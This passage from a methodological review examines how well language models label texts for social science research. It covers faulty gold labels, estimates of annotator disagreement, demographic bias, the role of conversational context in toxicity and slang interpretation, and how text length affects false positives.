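Correcting the faulty labels would raise GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.5% to 91%, but Pietroń and colleagues warn against using the higher figure. They did not check the 154 sentences on which both models agreed with the dataset, and some of those labels could also be wrong. If only eight of them were, accuracy would drop to 87%. The reviewers also knew that every sentence they judged was disputed, which may have made them more inclined to find fault with the original label.

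Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Humans Hallucinate Too*, looked for faulty labels with a method they call label-in-a-haystack. The prompt contains labelled examples, including the text that the model has to label, so the model could copy the answer. If it gives a different label, the researchers flag the dataset's label as suspect. Seeing a label in the prompt makes the model more likely to repeat it, so in principle it should reject only labels that are hard to defend.

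Six of the researchers' colleagues then checked samples of emotion labels. They judged whether a label was reasonable, meaning that someone who would have chosen differently could still accept the reasoning behind it. They also chose between the dataset's label and the model's replacement, shown in random order.

| Texts and model | Copied labels that reviewers found unreasonable | Changed labels that reviewers found unreasonable | Reviewers preferred the model's replacement |
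|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, GPT-4 | 5 of 30 | 26 of 30 | 41 of 56 |
| Tweets, GPT-4o mini | 18 of 60 | 27 of 39 | 31 of 39 |
| Reddit comments, GPT-4o mini | 9 of 37 | 17 of 23 | 25 of 26 |

The method is good at finding labels that these reviewers considered unreasonable, but this does not show that GPT-4 labels emotions better than people do. When GPT-4 labelled tweets without seeing the dataset's label, the reviewers preferred its answer in only 28 of 60 cases. The reviewers were all male student researchers aged 20 to 28, and other readers might have accepted some of the labels they rejected.

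Reviewers rejected between 17% and 30% of the labels that the model had reproduced, so agreement between a model and a dataset doesn't guarantee that the label is sound. This also applies to the sentences that Pietroń and colleagues left unchecked, though the rate may be quite different for arguments about the minimum wage.

Some faulty labels may come from the vote rather than from any annotator. Chochlakis and colleagues found that models rejected combined labels more often than the labels of individual annotators. When a text can have several emotions, a separate vote on each can produce a combination that nobody chose. If one annotator chooses anger and sadness, another anger and fear, and a third sadness and fear, each emotion gets two votes, and the combined label contains all three.

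### Do models express the spread of human answers?

When people differ for good reasons, the most informative label for a text may be a proportion, such as "60% of readers would find this offensive". Models express such proportions poorly unless researchers train them for this task.

One way to get a proportion from a model is to ask it for a label several times. Lu, Ma and colleagues did this with the offensive tweets, using five settings of the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers. They compared the share of "offensive" answers with the share of annotators who had chosen that label. On the tweets with a three-to-two vote, GPT-4o's mean squared error was 0.19. A model with GPT-4o's accuracy that gave the same answer all five times would have an error of about 0.24, and one that answered "offensive" half of the time would have an error of 0.01. GPT-4o's answers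 therefore hardly varied on tweets that divided people.

Lu and colleagues call this overconfidence, which is a fair description if a moderation team uses the repeated answers to decide which tweets a person should review. But the model was prompted to judge whether a tweet was offensive, not to estimate how many people would think so. A model could give the majority's answer every time and still be able to estimate how many people disagree.

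Researchers can ask a model directly to estimate how annotators split on a text. Pavlovic and Poesio (2024) tried this with GPT-3.5 in *The Effectiveness of LLMs as Annotators*, using four collections of potentially offensive, abusive or sexist texts. The model did badly, tending to answer either 80–20 or 20–80 whatever the actual split.

Ni and colleagues tested newer models, with 8 to 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), on labelling hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers. In more than 90% of paired comparisons, asking a model what proportion of people would choose each label matched the human split better than asking it for a label ten times. But the repeated answers were usually better at predicting the majority label.

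The study measures success in two ways. If a share p of annotators chooses "yes", the variance of their labels is p(1 − p), which is highest when they split evenly. The first measure is the correlation between this variance and the variance implied by the model's estimate of p. It shows how well the model identifies the texts that annotators disagree on. The second is the average distance between the model's estimate and p.

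On randomly chosen texts, the best correlations ranged from 0.18 for ambiguous emotions to 0.46 for hate speech. On strongly contested texts, where the minority made up between a third and a half of the annotators, the average distance was roughly 0.2 to 0.3 for models that received no examples. Answering "50%" every time would have given a distance of at most 0.17. The models were not told that all of these texts were contested, but their estimates were still too lopsided to identify them as contested.

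Asking ordinary chat models to think step by step generally improved their estimates, but models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers, such as DeepSeek-R1, did worse than comparable chat models in 82% of comparisons on the contested texts. Making these reasoning models think longer rarely helped. In a small sample of explanations, they mostly treated the guidelines as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the chat models gave more weight to differences in people's backgrounds. Many current models have had this kind of reasoning training, so the test is worth repeating on them. The title of *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) suggests that the problem persists, at least for emotions.

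Training on individual annotators' labels works better. Lu, Ji and colleagues trained two small models in two stages to label sarcasm, sentiment and offensiveness. In the first stage, each model learned to give a label, an explanation and a confidence score. Texts with high agreement had more weight in learning the label, and texts with low agreement had more weight in learning to explain why people might differ. In the second stage, they rewarded the model when its confidence was close to the share of annotators who had chosen its label, and when its explanation resembled a reference explanation.

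The table gives the average gap between the human split and the confidence of one model, Qwen3 8B. The constant-answer column is approximated from the average agreement in each dataset.

| Task | Always answer 50–50 | Before training | Trained on majority labels | Trained on disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Sentiment | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Offensiveness | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

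Before training, the model's confidence was further from the share of annotators who chose the label than a constant answer would have been for sarcasm, and barely closer for sentiment. The gap for sarcasm was especially large because the model also chose the wrong label about half of the time. Training on annotators' disagreement reduced the gap on every task and gave slightly higher accuracy than training on majority labels alone. For the post about being upset over who someone loves, the model's confidence in "negative" fell from 0.85 to 0.66, close to the 60% of annotators who had chosen that label.

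This approach needs thousands of texts with several labels each, which many projects lack. Training on a different task only partly makes up for this. When tested on sarcasm, models trained on sentiment or offensiveness had gaps of 0.30 and 0.26, respectively, which was better than the untrained model but no better than always answering 50–50.

### Do models side with particular groups?

If a model gives one confident label where people disagree, that label might consistently match one group's views. The evidence is mixed, but gender, race and education seem to have small effects on average.

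Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, compared the labels of GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash with those of individual annotators. The four datasets covered toxicity in social media posts, toxicity in Wikipedia comments, offensiveness and politeness. They used three prompts with each model, which produced about 75,000 model labels in total. They then used logistic regression to find what predicted agreement between a model and an annotator.

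Disagreement among the annotators was by far the strongest predictor of model error. The choice of model also mattered, and the prompt somewhat less, but neither had a consistent effect across datasets. Differences between demographic groups were small, and their direction varied. The models agreed more with white annotators on offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-white annotators on the toxicity of social media posts. Within a dataset, the three models generally agreed more with the same group, so Brown and colleagues suspect that the texts or the pool of annotators caused the differences.

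They report the group differences as probabilities between 0.46 and 0.55. These appear to be regression coefficients converted to a scale on which 0.5 means no difference. If so, the largest effect would mean that a model that agrees with one group 70% of the time agrees with another about 74% of the time.

The strong effect of human disagreement is partly automatic. If five annotators split three to two, no label can match more than three of them, so average agreement has to be lower than on a unanimous text. Brown and colleagues acknowledge this, and when they repeated the analysis without the measure of disagreement, the demographic effects remained about the same.

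*Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (2024) gives some reason for more concern. It reports how well labels from two of the same models correlate with those of separate ethnic groups. In one dataset that Brown and colleagues also used, the correlations across four groups ranged from 0.41 to 0.66 for GPT-4o mini and from 0.35 to 0.62 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. In another dataset, GPT-4o mini's correlations ranged only from 0.39 to 0.47.

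These results may be compatible. Brown and colleagues divided annotators into white and non-white, which could hide poor agreement with one group behind better agreement with others. But a raw correlation can be low for reasons unrelated to a group's views, such as a noisier average from a small group or harder texts given to its members. Brown and colleagues' regression controls for how contested each text was, so it gives the better estimate of the average difference, but it cannot rule out a larger gap for a particular minority.

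Dataset-wide averages can also hide problems with particular kinds of language. Chochlakis and colleagues used sentences containing slurs that LGBTQ people have reclaimed. Each sentence had two labels, one for if the author belonged to the group and one for if the author did not. The models were noticeably worse at reproducing the labels for in-group authors, though the stronger models improved with more examples. A researcher studying such a community could therefore get many false alarms from a model that shows no general demographic bias.

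Pavlovic and Poesio cite earlier research that found a single, left-leaning perspective in models' answers to subjective questions. Brown and colleagues did not have data on the annotators' politics, so they could not test for this. Such a leaning could matter for tweets like the one about Black Lives Matter, where a model's label may match the judgement of one political side even if the model agrees equally often with men and women.

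## What goes wrong when the meaning depends on context?

Some texts don't contain enough information for anyone to label them correctly. A model may mislabel such a text because its input lacks the necessary context, or because the input includes that context and the model misuses it. Missing context is often easy to supply, but misuse is harder to fix, and adding more context can make it worse.

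### Conversation, speaker and background knowledge

The surrounding conversation can reverse a comment's label. "Good, I hope it happens again" is harmless below a story about the local team winning the cup, but toxic below one about an attack on a mosque.

Meaning also depends on who is speaking and to whom. Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur and use it among themselves to express pride or friendship, so the same sentence can be affectionate from one writer and hateful from another. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), annotators from the affected communities said whether they would report a post if its author belonged to the group and if the author did not. The author's membership mattered more for some slurs than for others, and it made little difference for posts that the annotators considered derogatory.

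Other texts require background knowledge of a community or an event. In one Discord chat, "cheese pizza" was code for child sexual abuse material, but the message "isn't that the cheese pizza video?" seems to be about food if you don't know the code.

### Comparing four sets of labels

To find out whether a model lacks context or misuses it, researchers can ask people and the model to label the same texts with and without context. This gives four sets of labels. The table shows some possible results for one comment.

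| People: text alone → with context | Model: text alone → with context | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless → toxic | Harmless → toxic | The model needed the context and used it |
| Harmless → toxic | Harmless → harmless | The model ignored or misread the context |
| Harmless → harmless | Harmless → toxic | The context misled the model |
| Harmless → harmless | Toxic → toxic | The error has another cause |

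A researcher who had only the labels made with context could not tell the last two rows apart. In both, the model calls a harmless comment toxic, but removing the context would help only in the third row.

Labels also change for reasons other than the need for context. In *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021), the same crowd workers labelled each tweet twice, first on its own and then, three months later, with one to five earlier tweets. The combined label changed for 1,070 tweets (12%). Some changed because the context was necessary. Others changed because workers made mistakes in the first round, because the context misled them in the second, or because the tweet was unclear either way.

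A better design would therefore include a control in which people label some texts twice under the same conditions. If 5% of labels change anyway and 12% change when context is added, context accounts for only about 7 percentage points. The same control is useful for models, whose answers can vary between runs.

### The majority label depends on what people saw

In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) had one group of crowd workers label comments without context, while another group also saw the discussion title and the parent comment (the one being answered). The group with context labeled a larger share of the comments toxic. A follow-up, *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021), found the opposite on 10,000 posts, which people labeled toxic less often when they saw the parent comment. Context makes some comments look worse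 and others better, so the overall share can understate how many labels change.

Researchers can underrate a model that sees the context if they score it against labels made without context. Suppose context changes the majority label on 12% of texts. A model that reads every text in context exactly as people do would match the labels made without context only 88% of the time. It could score lower than a model that never saw the surrounding conversation.

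People may not read the context they are shown. In early trials, Pavlopoulos and colleagues found that workers who received several earlier comments tended to ignore them all. The researchers therefore showed only the parent comment and the title, and asked whether the parent was more toxic, less toxic or equally toxic.

### Interpreting cybercrime messages on Discord

Okatsu, Takada and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interpretation Difficulty in Harmful Online Communication*, gave people and models the same messages with and without context. They picked 100 messages that looked hard to understand from Discord servers linked to cybercrime and other harmful activities. Three graduate students wrote down what each message meant, first from the message alone, then with the 20 messages before it and the 20 after, and finally with access to the channel's full history, web searches and a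 locally run language model. The students then agreed on a reference interpretation for each message, and a security expert reviewed these interpretations.

Two open models from OpenAI, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, interpreted the messages under the first two conditions. Three other students judged whether each interpretation matched the reference. The table shows the number of full matches out of 100.

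| | Message alone | With 40 surrounding messages | With full history and outside sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, on average | 2.7 | 5.3 | 62.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 33 | 41 | Not tested |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 37 | 58 | Not tested |

The students gained little from the surrounding messages because they often didn't know the slang. They could sometimes tell that a conversation was about an illegal deal without knowing what the key term meant. The larger model gained 21 matches from the same 40 messages. It had probably learned much of the slang in training, and the conversation helped it choose the right meaning.

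The models still made mistakes when a coded phrase also had an ordinary meaning. One took the "cheese pizza" message literally. In another message, "How much djs left?", "djs" meant the Australian department store David Jones, but the model thought it meant discounts. Discord channels also mix several conversations, so a model has to work out which nearby messages are relevant. The models had no access to outside sources, so the study can't show how many errors a glossary or a web search would have fixed.

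The results also don't show that the models understand this slang better than people who know these communities. The students had trained in language processing, not cybercrime, and they wrote their interpretations in Japanese, which may have made English slang harder to handle. They had used a language model before agreeing on the reference, so the reference may favour the models. It probably favours the students' own final interpretations even more, since they wrote both.

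Interpreting a message is also harder than labelling it. A model could misunderstand "djs" and still correctly label the message as part of an illegal trade.

### Background information that causes new errors

When a text depends on background knowledge, researchers can try to retrieve that knowledge automatically, but the search can return the wrong information. For a tweet about Donald Trump and work visas, one method retrieved a definition of "trump" from card games.

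Brook and Markov (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, instead had the older model Gemini 2.0 Flash write a short paragraph of background for each of 21,480 tweets from the accounts of known hate groups. In about a third of the tweets, the hatred was veiled or implied. The researchers then trained small classifiers on 80% of the tweets, with and without the background, and tested how well these classifiers, rather than Gemini, labeled the rest.

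The best method raised the average F1 score for hateful and non-hateful tweets from 0.72 to 0.75. However, the classifier with background missed 158 hateful tweets (3.6% of the test set) that the one without it had caught. It also flagged 187 harmless tweets (4.4%) that the other had labelled correctly.

One missed tweet was "yes kill all christians". Gemini's background paragraph described the tweet as supporting violence, but the paragraph also included the history of Christianity. Brook and Markov suggest that such additions make a hateful post look more like a description. One false alarm was a tweet warning people against becoming a "groyper", a member of an American far-right movement. Gemini's background paragraph described the movement's racist views, and the classifier apparently attributed them to the writer.

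Since the overall score rose, the background presumably corrected more errors than it caused. It may not have caused all 345 new errors, because two classifiers trained separately can disagree about borderline tweets even when they receive the same information. Comparing two classifiers without background would help estimate how many of the errors arose this way. Some reference labels are also doubtful. For example, one tweet labeled hateful reports that more Israeli Jews are moving to Berlin.

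How the researchers added the background also mattered. The background paragraphs were on average more than four times as long as the tweets, so they could easily outweigh the original text. The best method processed the tweet and the background separately before combining them. When Gemini rewrote the tweets to include the background, the score fell to 0.71, slightly below the score with no background.

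### Parent comments barely helped trained classifiers

Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen (2026), in *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations*, tested whether the parent comment helps classifiers label a reply. They used four encoder models, which learn to assign labels from thousands of examples and do not answer written prompts. They trained one version of each model on English and Danish social media replies alone and another on the replies with their parent comments.

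The best average F1 score was 82.0% with the parent comment and 81.6% without it. Two other classifiers gained about 0.3 percentage points, and the fourth lost 2. With roughly 1,500 comment pairs held out for evaluation, the small gains could easily be due to chance. One classifier, mmBERT, gained slightly on average, but its F1 score for hateful replies fell from 0.55 to 0.37.

When the classifiers judged whether a reply agreed with its parent, their best F1 score was 0.71 without the parent and 0.72 with it. This is the most surprising result, because the task should require the parent. Perhaps replies usually reveal agreement through words such as "exactly" or "wrong", or perhaps the classifiers did not learn to compare the two comments. Human labels based on the replies alone would help distinguish these explanations, but the coders always had both comments. The results also don't show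 how well a prompted chat model would use the parent.

### Information about the speaker

Models can also misuse information about who is speaking. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024), models labelled the same political statements with and without the name of an Austrian party. They judged statements more positively when the prompt attributed them to the Greens or the centre-left SPÖ, and more negatively when it named the centre-right ÖVP or the far-right FPÖ. In an earlier study of human coders, only the names of the Greens and the FPÖ had such an effect. A researcher who wants to label the statement itself should therefore leave the party's name out of the prompt.

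A post containing a reclaimed slur can be impossible to label correctly without knowing who the speaker is. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested general-purpose models and moderation systems on 300 posts, each labelled by at least five members of the affected community. No system agreed reliably with the community, and all did worst on language reclaimed by Black people. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. The general-purpose models were GPT-4o and three small open models, so newer models may do better.

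Label definitions contain no information about who wrote a post. In this dataset, the annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the group, so a fair comparison has to give the model the same assumption. Otherwise, the model will be answering a different question from the annotators.

### Why the ChatGPT usage study showed ten earlier messages

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sampled about 1.1 million conversations for *How People Use ChatGPT* and labelled one user message from each, for example by topic and by whether it was related to work. GPT-5 mini assigned most of the labels, and the researchers had to decide how much of each conversation to show the model.

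Labelling whole conversations would have given the model the most context, but some people use a single long ChatGPT conversation for everything from recipes to spreadsheets, so no single topic label would fit. Labelling messages in isolation avoids this problem but makes some of them impossible to interpret. The study gives the example "10 more", which could be a request for almost anything. It is clearly a request for more ideas if the user has just asked for three cultural activities to do with teenagers.

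The researchers therefore had the model label one message at a time but also showed it the previous ten. They cut each message to 5,000 characters because very long inputs can make the labels less consistent. To judge whether users were satisfied with an answer, they also included the next two messages, since users often express satisfaction or frustration in their reply.

Because no one on the team read the private messages, the researchers checked their prompts against human labels on a public collection of chatbot conversations. They report that the model's labels correlated highly with people's. This supports the method as a whole, but it does not show that ten earlier messages is the best number to include. A researcher with a similar task could label a sample with zero, five, ten and 20 earlier messages and see where agreement with people stops improving.

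### What to put in the prompt, and what it costs

A prompt should make clear which text the model has to label. A prompt in *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) gives the title and text of a Reddit post and the conversation with the authors' names, then repeats the comment to be labelled and identifies it as part of the conversation. A prompt in *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) presents the parent comment as context and adds "Judge the reply only", although showing the parent comment did not stop the model from misreading "you". If a community uses its own slang, a short glossary may help more than including more of the conversation.

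The model should also get the same context and instructions as the human coders. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), for example, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues asked crowd workers and models the same two questions about each TikTok comment. The context may have to be limited to what people can reasonably read. Schouten and colleagues split long Reddit discussions into chains of replies, ideally five comments long, because asking people to read dozens of comments for each label was impractical.

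Context also makes each label more expensive. A model given ten earlier messages of up to 5,000 characters each may have to process 11 times as much text as it would for a single message. Having people select the relevant messages can cost even more. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Identify Conversation Threads in Collaborative Learning* (2025), models agreed best with people when given a limited window of messages already sorted into threads. Sorting by hand took far more time and money than sorting with a model, which still improved the labels.

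Including the surrounding messages also raises privacy concerns, because they often come from people whose texts the researcher does not need to label. Okatsu and colleagues ran their models locally to avoid sending sensitive chats to an outside company, which limited them to models whose weights they could download.

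## Do very short and very long texts cause more errors?

The longer a text is, the more false positives models produce, reporting things in it that the human coder did not. Very short texts seem to give models too little evidence for any label, but few studies have measured this directly. Long prompts do not necessarily cause the same errors as long texts, since most recent models can label many short texts in one prompt with little loss.

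### Seven models on 567 ethnographic texts

The most detailed evidence on long texts comes from anthropology. *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation* (Goodall, Shilton and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 567 descriptions of rituals from 73 cultures. The descriptions ran from 43 to 8,924 words, with a median of 653. The models ranged from Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters to DeepSeek V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and all of them are now at least a year old. Perplexity Sonar did not receive the descriptions and had to search the web for each ritual instead.

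The models looked for 121 features. The main set of 115 included whether the ritual was a funeral, whether people danced and how much psychological discomfort it caused. A single expert had labelled nearly all of this set. DeepSeek V3.1 had the best average F1 score on it, 0.41. On average across features, it found 64% of the cases that the expert had marked as present, but the expert had marked only 36% of the cases it flagged. Most features were rare, which lowers these scores. Only about 16% of the expert's labels were "present", and an annotator that always gave each feature's most common label would have had an average F1 of 0.02.

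The best models exceeded 0.60 on the purpose of a ritual and on movements such as dancing, which ethnographers usually state outright. They stayed below 0.30 on psychological discomfort and emotional arousal. Asking about a group of related features in one prompt, instead of one at a time, raised F1 by up to 0.07. Repeating each prompt ten times and taking the most common answer hardly helped. The prompts gave a short definition of each feature and no examples, so a fuller codebook might have improved the results.

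The other six features concerned people acting in unison. Two coders labelled each text separately and then resolved their disagreements, so models can be compared with people. The table shows the best F1 score against the agreed labels among 18 combinations of model and prompt.

| People acting in unison | Kappa between coders | F1 between coders | Best model's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singing | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
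| Dancing | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Praying | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Chanting | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Marching | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Other movement | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

Models generally did better on features that people agreed on more. The correlation between human kappa and model F1 was 0.61, but it was based on only six features. The models fell well short on singing, even though people coded it most reliably.

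The best model was slightly behind people on dancing. Its F1 score in one comparison was 0.79, while the F1 score between the two coders was 0.86. Goodall and colleagues conclude that it matched people because the human kappa was also 0.79, but kappa and F1 are different measures. The best model equalled or beat people only on the three features that people found hardest, and even there the comparison favours the models because it uses the best of 18 results.

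### False positives rise with length

Goodall and colleagues analysed more than a million individual labels from the main set to find out what predicted a correct label. They treated features the expert had marked absent separately from those marked present, and measured text length on a log scale, so every doubling counts as an equal step. Each additional standard deviation of length cut the odds of correctly rejecting an absent feature by 42% and raised the odds of detecting a present feature by 8%. Judging by the range of lengths, one standard deviation probably corresponds to a text two to three times as long.

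A 42% cut in the odds can mean a much smaller drop in the percentage of correct rejections. If a model correctly rejects 80% of absent features in a text of average length, the odds are 4 to 1. In a text one standard deviation longer, the odds fall to about 2.3 to 1, so the model correctly rejects about 70%, and its false-positive rate rises from 20% to about 30%.

Despite this change, the average F1 score fell by less than 0.02 per standard deviation. One plausible reason is that longer descriptions also contain more present features, and F1 rises with prevalence. Suppose that in the longer text the share of present features rises from 16% to 20%, and the true-positive rate rises from 70% to 72%. F1 then falls only from 0.51 to 0.49, even though the false-positive rate rises by half.

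Goodall and colleagues suggest that longer texts give a model more chances to find a misleading match. An idealised calculation shows how quickly such chances add up. Suppose each passage has a 1% chance of triggering a false match, for example because a procession resembles a dance. If the passages are independent, the chance of at least one false match in n passages is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is 5% for five passages and 39% for fifty. A model that checks 100 absent features would therefore report about five of them in the short text and 39 in the long one. True matches accumulate too, since a feature that the ethnographer mentions three times is harder to miss than one mentioned once. That would explain why detection improved slightly with length.

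Passages in real texts are not independent. A model that mistakes a procession for a dance in one paragraph may well do so in the next, so extra paragraphs add fewer new errors than the formula predicts. The basic pattern also appears with a single word. *"You" Is Not Toxic* reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of non-toxic news comments that didn't contain the word "you" and 51% of those that contained it four or more times.

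Another possible explanation for the ethnographic results is that the expert may have overlooked brief mentions in long texts, in which case some of the models' "false positives" are correct. The coders who labelled the six features of acting in unison did tend to miss them, with an average false-negative rate of 51% and an average false-positive rate of 4%. Goodall and colleagues did not report checking the passages that only the models had flagged, so the size of this effect is unknown. Difficult prose is a less likely explanation, since neither readability nor variety of vocabulary predicted the F1 score.

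### Longer texts also divide people

Goodall and colleagues analysed the effect of length only on the main set, where nearly all the labels came from a single expert, so their results do not show whether people also disagree more about long texts. Nakamura and colleagues tested this in an appendix to *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, using the 1,400 political texts that three people and 13 models had labelled. They tried to predict disagreement from six properties of a text: length, rare words, hedging, negation, unclear pronouns and defects such as misspellings. They compared each text only with others from the same original study, so differences between tasks could not distort the result.

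Length was the only property with a statistically significant effect. Longer texts went with more disagreement among both people and models, but only the link for people was significant. Nakamura and colleagues do not conclude from this that length affects people more than models, and the result does not show it, since two estimates of about the same size can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold.

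A separate analysis measured agreement between people and seven open models under 64 versions of the prompt. Agreement was about 3 percentage points lower on texts that were twice as long. Explicit classification rules, the most useful part of the prompt, raised agreement by roughly the same amount. Some of the drop on longer texts may reflect disagreement among the coders, since no label can match all of them when they disagree. Crowd workers' agreement with the three coders had no clear link to text length once the analysis accounted for the task.

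Length made almost no difference in another study. In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (Muki and Owolabi, 2026), four small open models sorted notes about violent events in Nigeria and Cameroon into six categories, such as battles, riots and protests. The correlation between note length and error was below 0.06 in absolute value for every model in both countries. The paper's figures show no consistent trend, although its text describes performance falling as notes get longer. The "very long" notes had lower error rates, but there were only 17 from Nigeria and two from Cameroon.

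The difference from the ethnographic study may come from the task. Each note describes one event, so a longer note mostly adds detail about that event. The models also had to choose exactly one category. A misleading phrase could still lead them to choose the wrong one, but false positives could not accumulate as they do when a model answers a hundred separate yes/no questions about a text.

### One long text or a hundred short ones

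A prompt can be long even when every text in it is short. Researchers usually send one text and one question per request, so they pay for the same instructions each time. Asking four questions about 100,000 texts this way takes 400,000 requests. Putting 25 texts and all four questions in each prompt reduces this to 4,000.

Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs by classifying one text at a time*, tested whether labelling texts in batches lowers accuracy. They used 3,962 tweets about content moderation, which Gilardi and colleagues had collected and which trained coders had labelled. Eight inexpensive models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, labelled the tweets in batches of 1 to 1,000.

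When labeling tweets in batches of up to 100, six of the eight models stayed within 2 percentage points of their single-tweet accuracy, while the cost fell by more than 80%. Claude Haiku 4.5 never lost more than 1.1 points, even in batches of 1,000. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano lost 27 to 36 points in the largest batches, partly because many of their replies were in an unusable format. Most models lost 5 to 9 points when judging whether a tweet was relevant in batches of 1,000, but several became more accurate at identifying its topic, perhaps because seeing many tweets together helped them tell the topics apart.

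Pipal and colleagues also varied the number of questions in the prompt. Going from one question to 25 lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 points for seven models and by 15.5 for GPT-5 nano. Adding questions also made the prompt longer, so to test the effect of length alone, the researchers padded the four-question prompt with background on content moderation until it was as long as the 25-question prompt. The models did as well on the padded prompt as on the unpadded one, which showed that the extra questions had caused the loss rather than the extra length.

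This result is compatible with the ethnographic one. In a batch of 100 tweets, the evidence for each label is in one tweet, and the model can ignore the other 99. In a 5,000-word description of a ritual, any sentence might contain the evidence, so the model has to consider all of them. The padding was also easy to ignore because it was in the instructions, not the text being labelled.

The study covered only short English tweets on one subject and tested each condition in a single random order. A researcher with longer texts would do well to label a few hundred both ways before relying on large batches.

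### Very short texts

The clearest measurements for short texts are of an older model, GPT-4. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of GPT-4 in Annotating Emotion Appraisal Ratings* (Ruder, Uusberg and Sirts, 2025) used 1,200 descriptions of emotional events. The writers had rated their own experience on 21 scales, such as how sudden the event was and whether they could have predicted it. Five human readers and GPT-4 then tried to guess these ratings from the text. The writers' ratings are an unusually good reference because they do not depend on how any reader interprets the text.

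Both GPT-4 and the readers made larger errors on shorter descriptions. The correlation between length and error was −0.79 for GPT-4 and −0.75 for the readers, and errors levelled off at around 400 to 500 characters. These correlations seem to come from averages over ten groups of texts. If so, they overstate how well length predicts the error on any single text, because averaging removes the variation within each group. The groups also differed greatly in size, and about 800 of the 1,200 descriptions were in the shortest group, which covered texts of up to 100 characters.

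People and GPT-4 had similar trouble with short descriptions, so the main cause is probably missing information. A writer who reports only "I passed my exam" knows whether this was a surprise, but a reader has to guess. GPT-4 also often returned empty or inconsistent answers for short descriptions. Newer models may no longer do this, but they still can't recover information the writer left out.

*MMSD3.0* (2025), a study of sarcasm in posts with images, tested a specially trained model on the same posts with their full text and with the text cut short. Shortening the text lowered accuracy from 86.4% to 73.4%. Average recall over the sarcastic and non-sarcastic posts fell further, from 84% to 65%, which is consistent with the cut having removed late clues to the sarcasm.

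This design rules out differences in subject or author, but shortened posts differ from posts that were written short. Someone who writes only six words usually chooses words that make the point on their own, while an arbitrary cut can remove the punchline. It can even remove the sarcasm, and then "not sarcastic" would be a reasonable label for what remains. Having people label the shortened posts would show how often that happens. The results also come from a trained classifier and may not carry over to a chat model that follows a codebook.

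A short text might be hard to label for at least three reasons. It may refer to something outside itself, as "He did it again" does. It may be ironic without showing it. For example, "Great work, everyone" is praise after a success and mockery after a failure, and a longer post would often mention which it was. Or it may contain nothing relevant, such as the comment "ok" in a study of political attitudes.

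When a text lacks the information needed to label it, any substantive label is a guess, so the codebook should include a category such as "cannot tell". Researchers then need to check that the model uses this category, because most of the models in Gu and colleagues' terrorism study usually filled in details that a report did not contain.

Some short texts are easy to label. Among the 14 political tasks, people agreed most on negative campaigning, where the texts were brief messages from an election experiment. One sentence is enough to identify negative campaigning if it openly attacks an opponent.

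### How to test for a length effect

Researchers can test for a length effect in their own data by grouping the human-labelled texts by length and calculating the model's true-positive and false-positive rates in each group. The length should include only the text being labelled, not the instructions or any surrounding conversation. The table shows an invented example with 400 comments per group.

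| Length | Toxic by majority label | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Kappa | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 20 | 60% (12 of 20) | 5% (19 of 380) | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Medium | 40 | 70% (28 of 40) | 10% (36 of 360) | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Long | 100 | 80% (80 of 100) | 15% (45 of 300) | 0.60 | 0.71 |

As comments get longer, the model finds more of the toxic ones, but its false-positive rate triples. Kappa and F1 rise despite the extra false positives, partly because toxic comments are more common among the long ones and both measures depend on prevalence. Raw agreement would mislead in the other direction, since it falls from 93% to 84% even though the model finds more of the toxic comments.

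Each length group needs enough texts that belong to the category and enough that don't. The 60% for short comments is based on 20 toxic comments, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%. If the category is rare, the researcher may have to find more short examples before she can estimate how often cases are missed.

The next step is to account for human disagreement. The simplest way is to repeat the table using only comments on which the coders were unanimous. If the false-positive rate still rises with length, split votes can't be the explanation. With more data, she can fit a logistic regression to the comments that the majority called harmless:

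log-odds of a false positive = a + b × log₂(length) + c × human disagreement

The odds of a false positive change by a factor of e^b when a comment is twice as long. A second regression, fitted to the toxic comments, gives the corresponding factor for the odds of a correct flag. Fitting the two separately keeps the share of toxic comments from affecting the result. If the texts come from several sources or cover several categories, the regressions should also include source and category, because long texts may come from different forums or concern different subjects than short ones.

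The effect of length is worth reporting both with and without a control for human disagreement. If length makes texts ambiguous, and that ambiguity causes errors, the control removes part of the effect. The estimate without the control shows how much worse the labels get on long texts, and adding the control brings it closer to the part of that decline due to the model itself.

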